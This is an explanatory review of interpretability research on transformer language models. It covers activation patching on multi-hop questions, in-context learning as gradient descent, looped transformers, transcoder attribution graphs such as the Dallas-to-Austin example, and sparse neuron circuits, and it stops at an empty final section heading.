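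They also changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and patched the original state back in at one token and one layer. If D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, the recovery score is

(D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed),

with negative values set to zero. If D is 3 for the original story, −2 for the changed one and 2 after patching, the score is 0.8. Patching at the changed word stops working once the information has moved on to other tokens. Patching at the last token starts working once the information has arrived there.

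In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer. The models therefore used more layers to combine information across tokens, partly because they started sooner. A measure of average depth could easily fail to reflect this increase, or even decrease.

Curth and colleagues say their evidence is limited. They used at most 30 stories for each patching test. In the main version, the original stories contained only brothers and sisters, so a model could find the new answer by noticing the one relation that differed, without working through the chain. When they repeated the test on more varied stories, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it no longer arrived earlier at the last token.

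### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning produced clearer results. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, either updating every weight or using LoRA, which here trained only small additions to the attention matrices. Both methods taught the models to solve new stories of familiar lengths. Patching showed that both kinds of model combined information across more layers when stories were longer, starting earlier and finishing later.

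Full fine-tuning was the only method that also made the readable answer appear later for harder stories. The fully fine-tuned models used much more of their depth for the task, but they lost their general ability to model language. They also did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, while the LoRA models kept their accuracy. Curth and colleagues suggest that the fully fine-tuned models had already used all their depth on the training lengths and had none left for longer chains.

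These results show that an ordinary transformer can learn to use more layers for longer problems. Pretrained models may do this less because they need some layers for other work, such as assembling words from fragments. But fine-tuning does not always teach a model to use more layers for longer problems. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps and found only marginal changes, affecting the last one or two tokens before the answer.

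### Questions that join two facts

Family stories state every relation in the prompt. In a harder test of composition, a model must join two facts from its training data, as in "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?" The model has to identify the friend and then recall their date of birth, without writing the friend's name.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 artificial facts about 2,000 entities, and on two-hop questions that left out 5% of those facts. The table shows how the model did on new combinations.

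| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop training | Used in two-hop training | Perfect accuracy |
| Learned only on its own | Used in two-hop training | Improved late in training |
| Used in two-hop training | Learned only on its own | Near chance |
| Learned only on its own | Learned only on its own | Near chance |

The model knew all the facts individually, so the failures came from combining them. The logit lens showed the linking entity (the friend in the example) by layer 5. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the layer-5 state with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact. As training went on, the model gave the right answer more often after this swap. Replacing the state with noise harmed performance, so the later layers did use this intermediate result.

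The failures depend on where in the model each fact is available. For a fact on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. Consistent with this, a linear map could predict the final state from the layer 5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but less well for two-hop questions. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, and they have never learned to do this for a fact that appeared only on its own in training. Performance improved substantially when Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up these facts from internal states, and sharing weights between the lower and upper layers also helped.

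This model composes, and its layers are not interchangeable, since the lower layers can retrieve facts that the upper layers cannot. However, the model is small, its data is artificial, and Zhang and colleagues chose the training questions so that a model could learn to compose. Ordinary text may provide fewer opportunities to learn this.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit with natural-language biographies of 100,000 invented people. A small GPT-2 model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions. They then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the pretraining data. In the best condition, this raised accuracy on two-hop questions about those people to 76%, even for those whose questions had not appeared in fine-tuning. Accuracy stayed at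 1–2% in every condition for people who had never appeared in two-hop statements.

Forgetting does not explain the failure, because in the best condition the model still answered 82% of single-fact questions about the second group correctly. If it could join facts and its errors were independent, it should have answered about 67% of the two-hop questions correctly. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the extra data taught the model associations about particular people rather than a general method for joining facts. The 76% may therefore include answers that the model recalled directly from pretraining. Three-hop accuracy stayed near 1% for both groups.

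The study measures only answers, so it cannot show whether the model failed to identify the friend or failed to use the result. The facts it tests are also stored in the weights, and the model has to retrieve them at a suitable depth. When the facts are in the prompt, as in the family stories, attention heads in many layers can read them. A model can therefore use more layers for a longer story and still be unable to combine two facts learned separately.

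## Networks known to refine step by step

Researchers have to infer from ablations and readouts whether successive layers of an ordinary language model refine an estimate. In a few other networks, the repetition is known from the design or from a derivation. Some small transformers fit a rule to the examples in a prompt by a procedure that researchers have derived mathematically, in which each step improves the previous answer. Looped transformers run one block of layers several times, so every pass uses the same weights. If these networks also contain specialised parts, refinement and specialisation can coexist.

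### A gradient step written as attention

Engineers train networks with gradient descent, which fits a model to data by repeatedly changing the model's weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can also carry out a step of gradient descent on the examples in a prompt, while the layer's own weights stay fixed.

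Suppose the prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) followed by a query x_q, and the right answer is w · x_q for some unknown w. The squared error on the examples is

L(w) = ½ Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)².

One step with learning rate η adds η Σ_i (y_i − w · x_i) x_i to w. Starting from w = 0, this gives w = η Σ_i y_i x_i, so the prediction for the query is

η Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q).

A linear attention head, which has no softmax, can compute exactly this sum, with x_q as the query, each x_i as a key and each y_i as a value.

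In a small example, the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query is 3 and η = 0.1. The hidden rule is doubling, so the answer should be 6. The attention scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the weighted sum is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by η gives a prediction of 3.0.

The construction takes further steps by changing the data instead of w. Each layer subtracts from every y_i the part that the current rule explains, and the next layer works on what remains.

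| Layer | Remaining targets | Added to the prediction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.75 | 5.25 |

Each layer halves the remaining error, and the prediction approaches 6. The layers are interchangeable, as the strong refinement account requires, since swapping two of them changes nothing and deleting any one gives 4.5 instead of 5.25. But every layer also contains a head with a specific function. It compares the query with each example and retrieves the remaining targets. Each layer also depends on the one before. If all three received the original targets, each would add 3.0 and the prediction would overshoot to 9.

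### What training finds

The construction shows what an attention layer could do. To see what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems. Each problem had ten examples, and each example's input x was made up of ten numbers. They put each x and its y in the same token, as the construction requires.

The trained layer had the same loss as one step of gradient descent with the best learning rate. On larger inputs than in training, both got worse to the same degree. After correcting for scale, the researchers could average the trained weights with the constructed ones without raising the loss. The averaging result is better evidence than matching outputs, because averaging two layers that reach the same outputs in different ways would usually raise the loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context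 Learner* (2023) proves that, with linear regression data, a single linear attention layer at the global minimum of its training loss implements one gradient step.

Deeper models were less simple. Both a shared layer run twice and a stack of five separate layers outperformed plain gradient descent. They closely matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, replacing x with

x − γ (Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ) x.

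This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where the examples are most spread out, so one learning rate suits every direction better. If the spread, measured as a sum of squares, is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step with γ = 0.5 reduces the ratio between them from 10 to about 2.8.

The researchers had to tune a separate learning rate and γ for each layer to match the five-layer model. So the layers seem to do the same kind of work in different amounts, and swapping them would probably reduce accuracy somewhat. The averaging test with the simple correction also failed for this model, so the evidence for its algorithm comes mainly from its predictions.

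### Copying as a gradient step

The same formula can perform the copying step of an induction head. Let x_i be a vector with a 1 in the place for one token and 0 elsewhere, and let y_i be the same kind of vector for the token that followed it. In the text A B C A, the pairs are (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A), and the query x_q is the vector for the final A. The product x_i · x_q is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the others, so the formula returns η times the vector for B.

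An ordinary induction head is faster at this task because it has a softmax. Suppose B has followed A three times and C has followed it once. One gradient step with η = 0.1 gives B a score of 0.3 and C a score of 0.1, and further steps over many layers bring the scores towards the observed proportions, 0.75 and 0.25. When the matches are exact, a softmax head that attends equally to all four gives those proportions immediately.

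With numbers, the two methods can reach different answers. In the doubling example, a softmax over the scores 3 and 6 gives weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the prediction is 3.9. Sharper attention can raise it only to 4, because a softmax head outputs a weighted average of the values it reads, and the largest is 4. Gradient descent reaches 6 because it fits a rule that can extend beyond the examples.

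von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, treat the two methods as opposite extremes of what attention can do. In their experiments, predictions based on similar past inputs got worse as the number of input dimensions grew, even with the softmax tuned for each number of dimensions. Predictions from a fitted linear rule barely changed.

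### Joining neighbours before optimising

In the 2023 study, transformers were trained to predict the next item in a sequence, which is closer to how language models learn. Each item was a vector, produced from the previous one by a linear rule with some noise. The rule was new for every sequence, so a model had to infer it from the sequence and could not memorise it.

Here each token contained only one item. To fit the rule, a layer needs pairs of an item and its successor, so an earlier layer has to combine neighbouring items first. In a seven-layer transformer, the first attention layer did this by attending to the current and previous positions, whatever the items were. A linear probe could recover the previous item from that layer's output almost perfectly. When the researchers hid part of the information, so that a prediction required several past items, the layer stored about four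 of them.

This first layer does the same job as the previous-token head in the induction circuit. Von Oswald and colleagues replaced softmax attention with linear attention in one layer at a time, which worked well in every layer except the first, provided the items had enough dimensions. Probes for the next item became more accurate with depth. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer models closely matched those of an optimiser after three and seven steps. The researchers had tuned the optimiser for accuracy, not to resemble the models.

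The 2022 study found a simpler version of this division. When x and y came in separate tokens, a two-layer model matched one step of gradient descent rather than two, because it used its first layer to join them. The loss dropped only after the first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token.

In these networks, the gradual computation needs the output of a specialised part, so the two can coexist. The specialised part can also limit the refinement. Von Oswald and colleagues gave models trained on sequences a list of the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂. The first layer joined every neighbouring pair, including y₁ with the unrelated x₂, so the later layers fitted a rule to these false pairs as well as the real ones. Adding a trained separator token between the real pairs improved the predictions considerably.

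The evidence that the later layers optimise is weaker than the evidence for the joining step. Stacking the simple gradient layer works poorly when each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the proposed optimiser uses most of its layers to transform the inputs and then takes one gradient step. The probes suggest that trained models improve the transformed inputs and the prediction together. In a six-layer model with linear attention, the researchers compressed each head from 3,200 numbers to 16 with little loss, but they found the resulting formula hard to interpret as an optimiser.

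### The dispute over language models

Researchers disagree about whether trained language models do anything similar. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues suggested that in-context learning in language models comes from mechanisms like those they studied, but they expected gradient descent to be only part of the explanation and possibly one method among many. In the later paper, they acknowledge that their sequences are far from language because the sequences consist of continuous values and have no deep hierarchical structure.

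The mathematical equivalence is weak evidence on its own, because it applies to every linear attention head. For any keys k_i and values v_i, the head's output Σ_i v_i (k_i · q) is the prediction for the query q after one gradient step from W = 0 on the error ½ Σ_i ‖W k_i − v_i‖². This is true even of a head that only copies punctuation. To support a specific claim about a language model, researchers would have to show that the keys represent the example questions, that the values represent the errors still to be corrected, and that later layers reduce those errors further.

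Work on function-vector heads suggests a different mechanism for some tasks. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* reports that adding one fixed vector per task can make a model perform the task without useful examples. A gradient step contributes a term of the form w · x_q, which varies with the query. A fixed vector seems better suited to selecting a task the model learned in training, although later layers could still apply it differently to each query.

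Another test is to shuffle the examples. A single gradient step sums over the examples, so their order doesn't affect it, and a model that relied on such a step would give the same answer after the shuffle. A deeper model might give a different answer, because its representation of each example can include information only from earlier ones. A changed answer would be evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis but not against every version.

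Supporters of the gradient descent explanation can cite behaviour that the small models share with language models. For example, false pairs in the regression lists make the error rise briefly before it falls, and von Oswald and colleagues note a similar early rise in language models. They traced the cause in their own models, but the rise in language models could have a different cause. Gradient descent is a well-supported explanation of how small transformers solve regression tasks, but it is still a hypothesis about language models.

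### Looped transformers

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block. Huginn, for instance, can run its block of four layers 16 or more times for each token. Some looped models receive the prompt again on every pass, while others receive it once and carry it forward in the residual stream.

Csordás and colleagues, who found little dependence between the later layers of Llama 3.1 70B, also looked briefly at MoEUT, a shared-layer model they developed with others. They suggest that it might use its layers more efficiently, especially when it is not modelling the question itself, but describe this part of the work as exploratory. MoEUT is also a mixture-of-experts model, so each pass can select different groups of weights from a shared pool. Any advantage could come from this selection as well as from repeating the layers.

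In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) let each layer learn how many times to repeat. Their models had 12 layers and about 200 million parameters. After each pass through a layer, a small extra component estimated the probability of stopping, and the layer's output was the average of its states weighted by these probabilities. The table compares the looped models with a 12-layer model of equal size and with a 36-layer model that needs as much computation as running each of the 12 layers three times. Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts text.

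| Model | Maths, bits per byte | Commonsense accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, one pass each | 2.163 | 47.7% |
| 12 layers, up to 3 passes each | 1.687 | 50.1% |
| 12 layers, up to 7 passes each | 1.659 | 49.8% |
| 36 separate layers | 1.801 | 52.3% |

Looping helped more with maths than with commonsense questions, where the 36-layer model did best. Frey and colleagues suggest that repetition helps a model manipulate information, while commonsense questions depend more on how many facts its weights can store.

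Later layers learned to repeat more than early ones, which suggests that they gained more from extra passes. The strong refinement account predicts no such difference. However, the loop counts are only a rough measure of this gain, because training did not penalise extra passes and a layer could have repeated many times simply because doing so did no harm.

### Looping without steady improvement

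Reusing weights does not guarantee that each pass improves the prediction. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) followed eight models pass by pass. In six of them, the first pass already determined the top prediction for 76–89% of answer tokens. Most of the remaining change in the output came after the top prediction was settled, and it often widened that token's lead.

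Only Huginn settled its predictions gradually. Its first pass settled 33% of the tokens, and it needed 8 to 11 of its 16 passes to settle 90%. Its accuracy in predicting the next token of maths problems rose from 45.4% to 62.0% over its passes. Ouro 1.4B was trained to use four passes, and its accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0% when the researchers ran it for six. The versions of Ouro trained for reasoning predicted the prompts best after the first or second pass on most datasets. These scores measure how well a model predicts the text of a problem, so a pass that lowers them could still help to solve the problem.

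Some looped models repeat one set of weights to compose a sequence of steps instead of improving one estimate. *Inside the Loop* (2026) reports on models that had to follow a chain of links from one item to the next. In most training runs, looped models followed about one link per pass when they had enough passes, and several per pass when they did not. Probes found the intermediate items, and patching confirmed that the models used them. If the chain runs from A through B and C to D, the state after the first pass represents B. B and C are equally wrong as answers, so the right answer can become readable suddenly on the last pass even though the model has made steady progress.

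### Specialised layers inside the loop

A loop can settle while its layers continue to do different things. Suppose the state is a single number, the first layer halves it and adds 4, and the second layer halves the result. Starting from 0, the state after the second layer is 2, then 2.5, then 2.63, and it approaches 2.67, while the state after the first layer approaches 5.33. Once the loop has settled, the first layer still adds 2.67 on every pass and the second still removes it. Someone who compared only whole passes would conclude that refinement had finished and miss the two large, opposite updates within each pass.

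In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found this kind of cycle in three of four models. Each layer approached its own stable state, and the layers passed through the same sequence of states on every loop. In the fourth model, Ouro, the states kept drifting.

Within each pass, the layers also went through stages like those that Lad and colleagues proposed for ordinary models. In Ouro, for instance, the logit lens became more accurate towards the end of a pass, then less accurate in the first layers of the next. Ouro had learned these stages without starting from an ordinary model.

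Blayney and colleagues also compared the Parcae models, another looped family, with a version of the same size that they trained to make only one pass. Both developed similar stages, which suggests that looping did not create the division of labour. The comparison is therefore directly relevant to ordinary models, but it describes broad patterns, such as how widely attention spreads in each layer, and does not identify circuits.

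### Whether heads keep their roles

The same head runs on every pass, so it could do a different job each time. Olszowiec and colleagues tested this in the last layer of each looped block. They used eight statistics to describe where each head attends, then divided the distance between a head's statistics on different passes by the distance between those of different heads. A score of 0 means the head's role is fixed, and a score near 1 means the head changes between passes about as much as it differs from other heads.

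The scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.44. About half of the movement was common to all heads, and removing it lowered the highest score to 0.24. Heads therefore kept recognisable roles in all eight models. The researchers contrast this with a looped image model whose heads changed roles between passes.

The result is limited because the statistics describe where a head attends but not what it writes, and because the test covers only one layer per model. Stability also follows partly from the mathematics of settling. Blayney and colleagues prove that when a layer's input stops changing between passes, its attention pattern must stop changing too. Early passes, and models such as Ouro that keep drifting, are therefore more informative. Blayney and colleagues found that Ouro's attention patterns were similar from one pass to the next over eight passes, but its behaviour drifted on later passes.

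A layer can also keep a stable attention style while what it computes changes. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, trained small looped models to take eight steps along a graph. With the same weights, a model advanced about one step per pass on some problems and about two on others.

Wu and colleagues then froze one of these models and trained a small linear map to change the state before an extra pass. One version made the model take one more step on 99.6% of test problems, up from 48.2% without the map. Another made it take two steps, with 98.2% accuracy. The map worked on each token separately, so it could not follow the graph itself. The frozen layers had to do that, and the incoming state determined how far they went.

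Attention accounted for much of this effect. Averaged over three models, copying the attention weights from a steered run into an unsteered one raised one-step accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%, and copying them the other way lowered it from 99.7% to 68.1%. In a version of Ouro 2.6B fine-tuned on a task about passing letters between people, copying the attention weights of just 16 heads gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 under full steering and none without steering.

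These findings conflict less than they seem to. A head that finds the next item will attend to different places as the current item changes, and this may barely show up in broad statistics. Steering also shows what the weights can do when researchers train a map to control them, which may be more than they normally do. But steering makes "one job per head" harder to define, since a head that retrieves whatever the state specifies could be said to have either one general job or many particular ones.

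### Repeating layers in ordinary models

All these networks either learned to loop or were trained on problems that suit repeated steps. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) tried repeating layers in frozen models that had learned to use each layer once. If the middle layers perform general refinement steps, running them again should improve the answer, just as a fourth layer in the doubling example would move the prediction from 5.25 to 5.63.

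Lys and colleagues looped every possible range of layers in Gemma 2 2B and tested each resulting model on WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. All of them scored below the original model, and some scored close to chance. This counts against repeating layers at will, but it doesn't rule out refinement. Even the trained regression layer of von Oswald and colleagues needed smaller steps when they applied it repeatedly, because training had set its step size for a single pass.

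Lys and colleagues therefore kept the looped state close to the original one, for example by averaging the states from all passes. They chose the range of layers that performed best on WinoGrande, usually around the middle of the model, and used the same range for five other benchmarks. The largest gain was 1.36 percentage points, for Gemma 2 2B on GSM8K (from 25.02% to 26.38%). This was the only gain larger than the stated margin of error among 51 comparisons across three models and three ways of combining states.

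With simple averaging, Gemma improved fairly consistently, with higher accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons on benchmarks that had not been used to choose the layers. Replacing the looped signal with random noise of the same size usually left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, so disturbance alone does not explain the gains. Llama 3 8B improved on only one of the four benchmarks not used to choose its layers. Because the looped and original models answered the same questions, counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong would be a more sensitive test than comparing overall scores.

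Lys and colleagues regard the gains as support for refinement, but a specialised retrieval head could also produce them if a second pass gave it a clearer signal to match. Repeating the layers while freezing individual heads at their first-pass outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

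## Circuits among features and neurons

The circuits described so far consisted mostly of attention heads or whole layers. A computation spread over many heads might still be confined to a few parts if researchers divided the model differently. Some have tried features learned from its activations, and others have gone back to single neurons. A third approach is to train models with few connections, so that their circuits are easier to see.

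### Superposition

An MLP layer multiplies the state by one matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of the layer's neurons. It then multiplies these activations by a second matrix. Many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

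Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. "Dog" is the pair of activations (0.5, 0), and "apple" is (1, 0.5). If "heart" were (0.5, 0.5), the activations for a text about both a dog and a heart would add up to (1, 0.5), the code for "apple". Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

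It can also make a local computation look distributed. Suppose a "Texas" feature has a value of 0.1 on each of 100 neurons, and a later component reads it by multiplying each value by 0.1 and adding up the results. The total is 1. Ablating any one neuron lowers it only to 0.99, so the neurons look like a hundred small, interchangeable contributors, but removing the whole pattern lowers it to 0.

To find such patterns, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. An autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another. A transcoder describes that step by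 learning to predict an MLP layer's output from its input.

### How attribution graphs work

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built circuits from transcoder features. The version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing* is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. With h(l) for the residual stream at layer l, f(l) for the feature activations there, and m̂(l) for the predicted MLP output,

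f(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) · h(l))

m̂(l) = Σ_{k≤l} D(k→l) · f(k).

Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make m̂(l) close to the real output m(l) while keeping few features active. JumpReLU replaces any value below a threshold with zero, so most features are inactive.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. In a smaller 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers with a transcoder's predictions and got the same top token as the original model on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

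To study a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model. They add an error term for whatever the transcoder missed and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values in the original run. The output then matches the original model's exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With these parts frozen, one feature's influence on another is simple to calculate. If feature s has activation f_s and its connection to feature t has weight w(s→t), s contributes f_s · w(s→t) to the input of t. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important nodes, which typically makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes".

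Attribution graphs that freeze attention don't explain why a head attends to a particular token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", an induction head can supply "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit of the same word, but not that the head attended there because "Aunt" came before it. The method therefore misses the main step in one of the best-understood circuits. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and say that in many other cases it makes their graphs "essentially useless".

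The grouping also makes a computation look more local than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them. A box labelled "say during" would have to contain several features, each active in some of the contexts. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so the number of parts in a circuit depends partly on the transcoder's size.

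### How the method can hide refinement

On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in layer 1. Because each of its features can write to every later layer, one node can represent a series of updates.

This makes graphs easier to read, and the chain can still be traced when the transcoder misses one of its features. But refinement would also look like a series of small updates in the same direction, so the graph could hide it. Ameisen and colleagues also report that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other in the layer-by-layer graph, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model contains the same loop, the cross-layer graph misrepresents how the model works.

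The training objective encourages this merging. It rewards a feature for reducing squared error and penalises it for the length of everything it writes. For weak features, the penalty is roughly proportional to that length. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per unit of length, and each update has a length of 0.05 and goes to a different layer.

| What the feature represents | Squared error removed | Penalty |
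|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Twenty updates in twenty layers | 0.05 | 0.022 |

A feature for a single update would add more to the training loss than it removes, so training would leave that update in the error term. One feature for all twenty updates reduces the loss, because the error removed grows with the number of updates, while the total length grows only with the square root of that number. In this simplified case, small repeated updates therefore appear either as one node or as part of the error, never as a visible series.

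Merging also removes any response to changes made between layers. Suppose a state starts at 0 and each of three layers closes half the gap to 8. The layers add 4, 2 and 1, and the state ends at 7. A single cross-layer feature could learn to write the same three amounts. If an experimenter subtracts 2 after the first layer, the original layers respond to the larger gap by adding 3 and 1.5, and the state ends at 6.5, only 0.5 below its normal value. The cross-layer feature still adds 2 and 1, so the state ends at 5, the full 2 below normal.

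Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement and original models respond differently to perturbations. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Missing self-repair could be one cause, though they suspect that the frozen normalisation factors explain much of the difference in the size of the effects.

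### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have memorised the association between Dallas and Austin, or identified the state first.

In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of a capital. The two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut, so the model seems to use both the shortcut and the route through Texas at once.

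Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features that promote naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

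The experimenters then inhibited the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the inhibition tests, because damage can change an answer in many ways but is unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. The result shows that later parts of the model can take a state as input and find its capital, which is composition in the sense used here.

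The swap does not show how much of the original support for "Austin" came through Texas. Suppose the two-step route adds 3 logits to "Austin" and the shortcut adds 2. Inserting California at twice the normal strength might then add 6 logits to "Sacramento", while "Austin" keeps its 2 from the shortcut. The model would answer "Sacramento", even though the shortcut had supplied two-fifths of the original support for "Austin". Reporting the smallest insertion that changes the answer would help. Lindsey and colleagues do report that some swaps needed stronger insertions, and that these involved places other than US states.

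Csordás and colleagues found that their depth score for Llama 3.1 70B did not rise with the number of hops in a question. But the score could easily miss an extra step like the one through Texas in the Dallas example, because it is an average position and leaves out work at the token where the answer appears.

The two studies also support claims of different scope and use different models. Lindsey and colleagues describe their examples as existence proofs, and a single prompt is enough to show that a model can compose two facts. Csordás and colleagues looked for a trend across questions, and shortcuts could flatten that trend even if the model composes facts in some cases. A more direct test would trace questions with one, two and three steps in the same model and record the layers where each intermediate answer appears.

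### Addition by two routes

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining an approximate sum with an exact last digit. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92, while features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for sums ending in 5. The two sum features together give the answer, 95.

In the middle of each route are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, which respond to particular pairs of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. The model needs a step like this. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers separately has an input of the form

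u(a) + v(b) + c,

where u(a) depends only on the first number, v(b) only on the second, and c is constant. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair that adds up to 5. Its input would have to be positive for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But the inputs for those two pairs have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of the wrong pairs would also give a positive input. The feature can detect a sum only if an earlier step has already combined the numbers.

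Interventions show that the routes are largely separate. Suppressing the features for a final 6 disrupted the exact route but left most of the approximate route intact. The model then answered 98, as expected if it had used 9 twice for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

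The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 also works outside explicit sums. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation for volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The publication year, 1995, is the sum of 1959 and 36. When they replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence of specialisation, because the feature performs the same addition in very different text.

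A logit lens could make this computation look like refinement. Suppose the model chooses among the numbers from 0 to 99, the approximate route adds 3 logits to each number from 88 to 97, and the exact route adds 3 to each number ending in 5.

| Routes completed | Logit of 95 | Probability of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1% |
| Either one | 3 | 7% |
| Both | 6 | 48% |

The logit rises in equal steps, and the order of the routes makes no difference. But neither route corrects the other, and each performs a specific function. Within each route, the lookup must still come before the sum. In the real model, almost no feature represents the complete answer until the very last layers.

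### How much the graphs explain

The Dallas and addition examples are two of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is an informal estimate, because "satisfying" has no fixed definition and they chose the prompts themselves.

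The remaining prompts are not evidence for refinement. A graph can fail because the crucial step is in the attention weights, because the transcoder has no feature for an important concept, or because the computation has too many parts to follow. In one attempt to trick the model with a garbled request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms. Sorting the failures by cause would show how often the computation itself has too many parts.

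### Circuits of ordinary neurons

Researchers turned to learned features because they believed that neurons were too polysemantic to form small circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this belief came partly from earlier comparisons that used the MLP layer's output, after its second matrix. Using the neurons' activations before that matrix instead produced circuits about 100 times smaller.

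The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours representing a concept in a single neuron. The second matrix then spreads each neuron's contribution over the whole residual stream. If one neuron writes to all 4,096 dimensions, describing its contribution may take thousands of entries in a list of output dimensions but only one in a list of neurons. This is direct evidence that the apparent size of a circuit depends on the units used to describe it.

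Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with prompts such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They compared each prompt with a version in which the subject had the other number. A neuron's score was

(activation on the original − activation on the other version) × gradient,

where the gradient estimates how much the neuron's activation affects the gap between the two verbs' logits. They kept the neurons with the highest scores and replaced the rest with their average activations.

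About 200 of the model's more than 450,000 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness on 40 new pairs for each type of sentence. Ablating only those 200 removed almost all of the model's preference for the right verb. By this measure, ordinary neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoder features. The circuit doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because it leaves the attention heads running, and they have to carry the subject's number to the verb. Subject-verb agreement is also a simple choice between two known words.

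The study also repeated the Dallas experiment in an instruction-tuned version of the same model. Small groups of neurons carried steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering them changed the answer. The intermediate step is therefore not just a product of the cross-layer transcoder, nor is it unique to Claude. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons substantially harder to interpret than transcoder features. This is consistent with the agreement result, because a neuron can be useful in a small circuit for one task and still be hard to describe across all text.

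### Models trained to have simple circuits

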